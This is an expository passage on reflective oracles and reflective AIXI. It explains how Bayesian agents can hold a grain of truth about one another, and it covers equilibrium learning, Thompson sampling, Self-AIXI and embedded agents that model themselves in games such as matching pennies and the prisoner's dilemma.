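Giving an agent more computing power, such as a halting oracle, still doesn't let its hypotheses include agents like itself. A halting oracle can determine whether a program halts only if the program doesn't use that oracle, so the agent can predict ordinary programs but not another agent with the same oracle.

The game of matching pennies shows why computing power alone doesn't let two agents predict each other. Each player chooses heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power that know each other's code. If each runs the other's program to predict its choice, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever finishes. Even if both could predict correctly, there would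 be a contradiction, because the second player would choose the opposite of whatever the first chose, and the first would then want to switch.

Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomize. Fallenstein and her co-authors put the randomness into an oracle. A query to this oracle has three parts: a program T, an input x and a fraction p between 0 and 1. The program may flip coins, and it may call the same oracle. The query asks whether T, given x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

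1. If T outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1 with certainty.
2. If T outputs 0 on input x with a probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers 0 with certainty.

In all other cases, the oracle may give either answer or pick one at random with any probability. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle must answer 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 when p is above 0.7. It may give either answer when p is from 0.5 to 0.7. If a program always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle has this freedom only when p equals the probability that the program outputs 1.

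This small freedom blocks the diagonal argument. Consider a program that uses a standard trick to access its own code, asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

- If r is above 1/2, the program outputs 0 more than half the time. The oracle must then answer 0 with certainty, which makes r equal to 0, a contradiction.
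- If r is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then answer 1 with certainty, which makes r equal to 1, again a contradiction.
- If r is exactly 1/2, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither condition applies.

So every reflective oracle returns 1 on this query with probability 1/2. A diagonal argument relies on reversing an answer, but reversing a fair coin flip leaves its probabilities unchanged.

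Showing that one oracle can meet the conditions for all queries at once is harder, because a program can query the oracle about a second program that queries it about the first. *Reflective Oracles* proves that such an oracle exists using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. John Nash had used the original theorem to show that every finite game has an equilibrium. For suitable finite sets of queries, one can construct a game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers.

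### Finding an oracle by search

The fixed-point theorem gives no method for finding the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a search that converges to one. The search starts from a list of all possible queries. At level k, each candidate oracle assigns an answer probability to each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). Level 3 has three queries with nine possible values each, which gives 729 candidates.

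To test a candidate, the search runs each program in the first k queries for k steps, using the candidate's answers. It stops any run that calls the oracle about a query further down the list. Then it checks the two conditions against the resulting outputs. Stopping runs early can only make the measured probabilities too low, so the test never rejects a rounded version of a true reflective oracle. From a candidate that passes, the search moves to a candidate at level k + 1 that also passes and agrees with the old one up to rounding. If there isn't one, it backtracks.

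Since a reflective oracle exists, its rounded versions form a path that never ends, so the search can't run out of candidates. Each level has finitely many candidates, so the search backtracks to each level only finitely often, and its choice there eventually stops changing. The oracle it converges to is therefore limit computable, although no general procedure shows when a choice has stopped changing. No reflective oracle is computable, because if one were, a program could calculate the oracle's answer to a query about itself and do the opposite.

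A similar argument shows that a reflective oracle can't replace a halting oracle, which is surprising because it answers questions about what programs output. Suppose some program could decide halting using whichever reflective oracle it was given, and give it the limit computable one. A program could then work out in finite time where the search above will settle. We could therefore write a program that calculates how likely the oracle is to answer 1 to a query about that very program, without making the query, and then outputs the less likely answer. Nothing in this program is random, so the oracle has to answer the query with certainty and correctly. But the program outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction.

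This excludes only a method that works with every reflective oracle. An oracle is free in how it answers questions about programs that never stop, so a particular oracle could encode extra information in those answers. Wyeth and colleagues point out that any probability distribution over sequences, however hard to compute, is computable with some reflective oracle.

### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) used this oracle in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* to define reflective AIXI, a Bayes-optimal agent whose hypotheses are all environments computable with a reflective oracle. The 2016 paper worked out the construction in detail. It fixes one reflective oracle for all agents. Each hypothesis is a program that can call this oracle. The program takes the history and the agent's latest action as input and outputs the next percept bit by bit. The agent's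 own actions are free inputs, as in AIXI.

Some of these programs run forever on some inputs, so their probabilities add up to less than 1. To fill the gap, we can ask the oracle whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then try 3/4 or 1/4 depending on the answer, and keep halving the interval. For the program that outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, this search ends somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7. If it ends at 0.6, the completed program outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, neither of which is lower than before.

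A program can produce a bit without finishing the search. At each stage, it flips a fair coin. On heads, it outputs the oracle's current answer, and on tails, it goes on to the next fraction. This takes two flips on average and gives a 1 with exactly the right probability. Completion turns every oracle program into a proper environment, so a list of all such programs is also a list of the whole class, without the missing probability found in AIXI's class.

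Next, the mixture has to belong to the class. Write ξ for the mixture before completion and ξ̄ for the mixture after it. The probability of the next percept is

ξ(eₜ | past, aₜ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · [ν(past) / ξ̄(past)] · ν(eₜ | past, aₜ)

Here w(ν) is the prior weight of environment ν, for example 2^(−K(ν)), and ν(past) is the probability that ν gave to the percepts so far. The bracket updates the weights by Bayes' rule and uses the completed mixture only for the shorter history, so the definition isn't circular. A program with the oracle can approach this sum from below, so the mixture is one of the oracle programs, and its completion is in the class.

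The completed mixture also keeps the dominance property on which AIXI's learning results depend. Completion never lowers a probability, so ξ̄(eₜ | past, aₜ) is at least as large as the sum. Multiplying both by ξ̄(past) cancels the denominator, and for every ν in the class

ξ̄(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≥ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

Fallenstein and colleagues had a simpler argument for priors whose weights add up to 1. An algorithm draws an environment at random from the prior, calculates the probability that this environment would have produced the percepts so far, and keeps it with that probability. Otherwise it draws again. The kept environment then produces the next percept. This procedure applies Bayes' rule by trial and error, but the argument doesn't cover the weights 2^(−K), which add up to less than 1.

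The step that puts AIXI outside its own class is the comparison of action values, with its possible ties. Reflective AIXI leaves this step to the oracle. Let V(α) and V(β) be the values of two actions, each between 0 and 1. With the oracle, a program can calculate both to any accuracy, and so can output 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. It takes α if the answer is 1 and β if the answer is 0.

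| V(α) | V(β) | Probability of a 1 | Oracle's answer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 1 | α |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 | β |
| 0.7312 | 0.7311 | 0.50005 | 1 | α |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Either, possibly at random | Either |

The agent never has to detect a tie. If the values differ at all, the oracle must give the right answer, and if they are equal, either answer is right. This method comes from *Reflective Oracles*, which applied it to single decisions. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then the winner with the third, and so on. Leike and colleagues proved that this gives an optimal policy for every environment in the class, and therefore for the mixture.

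This solves the grain of truth problem for a very large class. A second reflective AIXI is a program that calls the oracle, so combining it with any computable game forms an environment in the first agent's class, with positive prior weight. The first agent and the game likewise form an environment in the second agent's class. Neither agent needs to be told which parts of its environment are players. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted this because players in the real world are no more fundamental than rocks or clouds.

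In matching pennies, two agents of this kind that each play optimally against the other's actual policy must both choose heads with probability 1/2. If one favoured heads, the other would have a strictly better side, the oracle would have to name that side, and the first agent would want to change its policy. At probability 1/2, both sides have equal value, and the oracle's random answer decides which one the agent plays. No real machine contains a reflective oracle, and Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor say that real systems will need to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another.

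### Why the impossibility theorems do not apply

Before 2016, theorems in game theory suggested that no large class could have a grain of truth. John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that, in repeated games such as matching pennies, no class of policies meets all four of these conditions:

- **Learnability:** each agent learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class remains closed under simple changes to a policy, such as swapping the names of the actions.
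- **Purity:** for some fixed ε above 0, every randomizing policy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which only ever takes actions to which the randomizing policy gives a probability above ε.
- **Consistency:** each agent always has a policy in the class that is within ε of the best response.

The conflict is roughly that any deterministic policy in matching pennies loses at every step to some opponent. Because of symmetry, the class includes that opponent, but an agent that learned to predict it would stop losing to it.

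The policies computable with a reflective oracle meet every condition except purity. To show this, Wyeth and colleagues number all the oracle programs and construct a policy that acts against each in turn. At step t, the policy queries the oracle about whether program t is more likely to choose action 1 after the current history, then takes the opposite action. If program t is deterministic, the oracle's answer identifies its choice, so the constructed policy gives that choice probability 0. Every deterministic policy in the class is one of the numbered programs, so at the step matching its number it takes an action that the constructed policy never takes. The constructed policy therefore has no deterministic counterpart.

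The constructed policy is also on the list. If it is number 1,000, then at step 1,000 it queries its own action and does the opposite, so it has to act at random there, like the self-reversing program above. It can therefore differ from every deterministic policy in the class and still belong to the class.

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young consider players who don't know each other's rewards exactly. Suppose that before a game of matching pennies, chance shifts each player's rewards by a small random real number that only that player learns. If a match on heads is now worth 0.99 to the first player instead of 1, that player is indifferent only when the predicted probability that the second player chooses heads is exactly 1/1.99, or about 0.5025. The second player doesn't know this number, and the chance of hitting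 it exactly is zero. So the first player always has a strictly better side and doesn't randomize, and neither does the second. But if players don't randomize and learn to predict each other, each will exploit the other, which changes the behaviour they had learned to predict. Foster and Young conclude that in some games rational players can't learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* restates the result as an uncertainty principle: with enough initial uncertainty about rewards, rational players can't learn to predict one another even in an endless game.

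The theorem doesn't contradict the 2016 result, because that result covers almost none of these perturbed games. There are only countably many oracle programs, so almost certainly none of them can compute a real number drawn at random from a continuous range. Exact ties within the class also aren't coincidences. The mixture includes programs that sometimes never stop, and the oracle determines how they are completed. Wyeth and colleagues argue that this gives the oracle enough influence over the mixture to make the values of two actions exactly equal.

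Under this reply, Foster and Young's theorem still holds, and the solution doesn't cover their games. The class covers payoffs rounded to finitely many digits, but learning is slower. Each random digit adds about 3.3 bits to the shortest description of a player with that payoff, so under the weights 2^(−K) it reduces that player's weight in the opponent's prior by a factor of about ten.

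## What do such agents learn to do, and can they also model themselves?

An agent with a grain of truth can learn to predict other agents as capable as itself, but it may still act badly among them. Its performance depends mainly on whether it knows the rules of the game. Bayes-optimal agents that know the rules end up close to an equilibrium, while those that don't can follow a bad policy forever unless they explore more than is optimal under their own beliefs.

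### When the players know the game

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which each player knows its own rewards, but not necessarily the others', and sees everyone's actions after each round. If the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, then for any ε > 0 they eventually behave almost exactly as in some ε-Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player could gain more than ε by changing its own.

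The argument has two parts. First, each player's predictions converge to the truth for the whole future, not just the next round. They converge only for what actually happens, so a player may stay wrong about how the others would respond to a move it never makes. Second, in these games such errors don't affect the result. Suppose a player never defects because it wrongly expects lasting punishment. We can replace the others' policies with ones that would punish it in exactly that way. Nobody defects, so the play stays the same, but now the player's belief is true and its policy is a best response to the others' new policies.

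In 2016, Leike and colleagues wrote that their solution immediately implied this convergence. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three who wrote the 2016 paper, later found that the paper had not fully formulated or proved the result. It had built a class of environments, but Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs separate beliefs about each opponent's policy. It also said that all players must know that the others are Bayesian, which isn't necessary.

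The repair starts from the class of all policies computable with the reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues construct one policy in this class, ζ (zeta), that dominates every other. They build it like reflective AIXI's mixture, but with the roles of actions and percepts swapped. Each player uses ζ only to predict its opponents, modeling each of them as ζ, and plays a best response to those predictions. This best response is computable with the oracle, so it belongs to the class and ζ dominates it. Each player's beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth about what the others do, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies.

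In matching pennies, it follows that players who care almost only about the current round both eventually choose heads with a probability close to 1/2. Players who already know each other's policies must do the same, but the result is surprising here because the players start without that knowledge, and learning alone has to bring their beliefs to the exact ties at which the oracle randomizes.

Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to start with an equilibrium policy. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player who has seen an opponent favour rock should play paper rather than choose at random. In their account, players reach equilibrium by learning.

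The agents may still learn behavior that is bad for all of them. In the small class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two Bayes-optimal players either both cooperate forever or both defect from some step on. Permanent defection gives each player 1/4 per step instead of the 3/4 from cooperation, but it is an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't exclude it.

### When they do not know the game

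Reflective AIXI starts with less knowledge because it treats the game and everyone else in it as a single unknown environment. That environment is among its hypotheses, so it learns to estimate the value of its own policy correctly. Leike and colleagues show that two such agents can still play matching pennies forever without approaching an equilibrium.

Call the two sides of the penny α and β. Agent 1, which wins when the choices match, repeats ααβ, while agent 2 always plays α:

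| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | α, reward 1 | α, reward 1 | β, reward 0 | 2/3 |
| Agent 2 | α, reward 0 | α, reward 0 | α, reward 1 | 1/3 |

Either agent could get a reward of 1 at every step against the other's fixed pattern, agent 1 by always playing α and agent 2 by repeating ββα. Neither tries, because each has a dogmatic prior, which gives a very high probability to "hell" (a reward of 0 forever) if the agent ever departs from a particular policy.

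One way to build such a prior is to give every environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but sends the agent to hell once it departs. Suppose each twin gets 99 times the weight of the original. While the agent follows the policy, both hypotheses predict the same percepts, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio. Departing is worth at most 0.01, while following the policy is worth about 2/3 to agent 1 and 1/3 to agent 2. (If an agent initially expects less from following the policy, a larger ratio will keep it from departing.) Both agents have a grain of truth and correctly predict everything they see.

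If agent 2 had known the rules, it would never have settled for 1/3. Whatever it believed about agent 1's next move, it would have known that the better of its two sides wins at least half the time. Without such knowledge, agents can do almost anything. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any game and any deterministic policies, however foolish, there are beliefs that make each policy optimal and that the agents' experience never contradicts.

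### Thompson sampling

Leike and colleagues avoid the problem of dogmatic priors by changing how the agent acts on its beliefs. With Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Each stretch lasts until only a small share of the total discount weight is left. If every reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before and the share is 1%, a stretch lasts 44 steps. The share is reduced over time, so the stretches grow longer.

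In the example above, an agent that assigns 1% probability to environments without a hell samples one of them about once in a hundred draws. It then does whatever is best in that environment, even if this means departing from its habit. As soon as it receives a reward after departing, the twins' weight drops to zero. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs would never have departed from its habit to find this out.

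Thompson sampling is "asymptotically optimal in mean", which means that in every environment in the class, the expected gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value still achievable tends to 0. The policy is computable with the reflective oracle, so the class also includes environments that contain other Thompson samplers. If all agents use Thompson sampling, each agent's probability of playing within ε of a best response therefore tends to 1. This holds in any computable game, even if no agent initially knows that it is in one. If the oracle is limit computable, the policies are too.

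Wyeth and colleagues add a condition on the prior. Its weights must add up to exactly 1, and a program with the oracle must be able to calculate them to any desired accuracy. The weights 2^(−K) don't meet this condition because they add up to less than 1. If they added up to 0.8, the first draw would have a one in five chance of returning no environment, leaving the agent with nothing to plan for. Leike and colleagues called the shortfall unimportant, which is true for the mixture because the oracle can fill in its missing probability. But Thompson sampling needs the individual weights, and completing each one separately might not make them add up to 1. Suitable priors are easy to find. For example, the i-th program on a list can get the weight 1/(i(i + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on.

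The theorem doesn't bound how long the agents take to get close to equilibrium. The agents also don't learn how the others would react in situations that never arise, so their policies may be poor responses there.

Exploration is also risky, because some environments contain traps, where one wrong action permanently destroys the chance of reward. A Thompson sampler may enter a trap to test an unlikely hypothesis. The optimality criterion doesn't penalize this, because it compares the agent with the best that is still achievable, and once no action can earn a reward, every policy is optimal. The dogmatic agent would be safer in an environment with a real hell, even though its fear of hell is absurd in matching pennies.

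### One oracle for everyone

All these results assume that every agent uses the same reflective oracle. This is a substantial assumption because many such oracles exist, and they can differ in how they break ties and how they complete programs that never stop.

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each gets a reward of 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Each driver's program is defined as the best response to the other's program. Leike and colleagues prove that such programs exist and form a Nash equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on the oracle. Both drivers keep left with one oracle and right with another, so they may collide if they use different oracles.

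Learning doesn't necessarily solve this, because a policy that is computable with one driver's oracle may be outside the other driver's class. Ordinary computable opponents don't cause this problem, since every reflective oracle's class contains them. Two agents could approach the same oracle by running the same search for it, but their designers would have to agree on every detail of the search, including the order of the queries.

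Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for human players. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The most natural case is a single agent that uses one oracle to reason about both its environment and itself.

Reflective AIXI doesn't reason about itself in this way, because it still treats its own actions as free inputs. It can have a hypothesis about another robot with the same chip and program, including how that robot picks its actions, but it doesn't model what produces its own next action. It is as dualist as AIXI, and the anvil argument applies to it unchanged.

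### Agents that predict their own actions

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which has one mixture over environments and another over policies it might be following. AIXI plans by searching through all its possible future actions, whereas Self-AIXI considers only its next action and chooses the one that looks best, assuming it will then behave as its self-model predicts.

This can develop into long-range planning. At first the agent looks one step ahead and uses a crude self-model to predict its actions after that. Once the self-model has learned to predict choices made this way, looking one step ahead amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on. Game-playing programs such as MuZero use a related method in which they train a network to imitate the results of their own search.

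For this to work, the self-model has to learn the policy the agent follows, so that policy must be in the self-model's class. The 2023 paper assumed this without constructing such a class. Wyeth and colleagues used the class of policies computable with a reflective oracle, with ζ as the self-model. The oracle compares the values of the actions as before, so Self-AIXI's policy is in the class and ζ dominates that policy. Meulemans and colleagues independently reached a similar result.

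The proof that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI still has a gap. Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure reward of 0.4 or enter a corridor with two forks. Turning correctly at both forks gives a reward of 1, and anything else gives 0. The agent knows this, but its self-model assigns only a probability of ½ to its turning correctly at each fork, so it values the corridor at ¼ and takes the 0.4. It would actually turn correctly both times, but since it never enters the corridor, it may never get the evidence that would correct its self-model.

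Catt and colleagues exclude such cases by adding a condition, roughly that the self-model's plans are not much worse after unusual actions than after expected ones. Nobody has shown that any suitable pair of classes meets this condition, and Meulemans and colleagues report that Solomonoff-style mixtures don't. Their own approach doesn't need the condition because the agent searches further ahead as time goes on.

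Self-AIXI predicts itself but doesn't treat itself as part of the world. Its actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and its percepts change only its beliefs about the environment. So if it learned that it always cooperates, it would conclude nothing about whether a copy of itself would cooperate.

### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, remove this separation. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a "universe" that assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. As in joint AIXI, a single mixture covers both, and the agent updates it on everything it does and sees. The agent's own choice can therefore be evidence about other agents.

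The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two identical agents care only about the current round. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent initially assigns probability p to the other being its exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior.

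Cooperating costs 1, whatever the other agent does. But if the other is a copy, it will make the same choice, and having a partner who cooperates is worth 2. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore 2p − 1, so the agent cooperates when p is above 1/2. Suppose p starts at 20%, half the policies in the prior (by weight) defect in the first round, and 20% would defect in the first two rounds against a defector:

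| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Prior weight of policies that fit | Probability of a copy | Expected gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | −0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | −0.33 |
| 2 | 20% | 56% | +0.11 |

The probability of a copy rises because a copy is certain to match the agent's choices, while an independent policy matches them only by chance. From the third round on, both agents cooperate. But if policies that always defect had made up 30% of the prior, p could never have risen above 45%, and both agents would have defected forever.

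Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours a high initial p, because describing two copies takes about half as many bits as describing two different agents of similar complexity. This is true of any particular pair of long programs, but there are far more pairs of different programs than pairs of copies, so the total probability of a copy still depends on the programming language. Mutual defection adds little evidence of a copy, because many short programs produce it.

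The agent's reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, and a causal theorist would object that the agent can't influence another agent that chooses at the same moment. This holds in every universe in the agent's class, where the two agents choose independently given the past and defecting would earn 1 more. An agent that doesn't update on its own current choice therefore always defects.

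A defender of the evidential view can note that two evidential copies get 2 each, while two causal copies get 1 each. The causal theorist can accept this and reply that either evidential copy would have got 3 by defecting, given what the other did. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential rule because it opens new ways to cooperate and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities, which don't easily allow for causal interventions. They also argue that it is the rational rule for agents that share parts of their workings, but the causal theorist needn't accept any of these reasons.

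A small detail in a formula can determine which of the two theories an agent follows. Wyeth and colleagues noticed that one equation in the Self-AIXI paper omits the update on the latest action, which would make the agent a kind of causal decision theorist for one step. They think this was probably unintended.

Agents can also reach this cooperation without modelling themselves. Meulemans and colleagues describe a dualist agent that doesn't know the rules and gives some probability to an environment that copies its action. It cooperates under the same condition on its prior, but because it falsely believes that its choice causes the other's. Once both agents always cooperate, neither belief is ever tested. Dogmatic beliefs can trap embedded agents too, and the paper leaves adapting Thompson sampling to these agents for future work.

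An agent with a self-model also doesn't necessarily use it. The paper's fully optimizing agent ignores its self-model when planning and assumes it will choose the best action at every later step, as joint AIXI does. A second version looks a limited number of steps ahead and relies on the self-model after that. If it has learned that damage to its chip would turn its later actions into noise, it can count that as a loss, which is closer to what the anvil argument requires.

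### An oracle for one predictor

These agents need a grain of truth about universes that contain them. Meulemans and colleagues provide it in two ways. The first extends the reflective oracle from environments to universes. The second uses a new oracle, the "reflective universal inductor", which answers queries about whether a single predictor, given a string of bits, assigns a probability greater than p to the next bit being 1. The predictor is a mixture over all programs that may consult this same oracle, and the paper proves that a consistent oracle of this kind exists.

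The new oracle improves on a reflective oracle by leaving out programs that never produce another bit, which makes its mixture closer to Solomonoff's. A reflective oracle arbitrarily assigns these programs' missing probability to 0 or 1, which affects the mixture's predictions. Meulemans and colleagues concede, however, that these arbitrary assignments don't prevent learning in computable environments.

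However, the new oracle has three limitations that the reflective oracle doesn't. It is built around one particular prior, so all agents that use it must share that prior. Each program must also set a limit on its oracle calls for the next bit before making any of them. Because of this limit, an agent can search only a finite number of steps ahead. The last restriction matters less over time, since agents that search progressively further and more accurately still converge to nearly best responses to their own beliefs.
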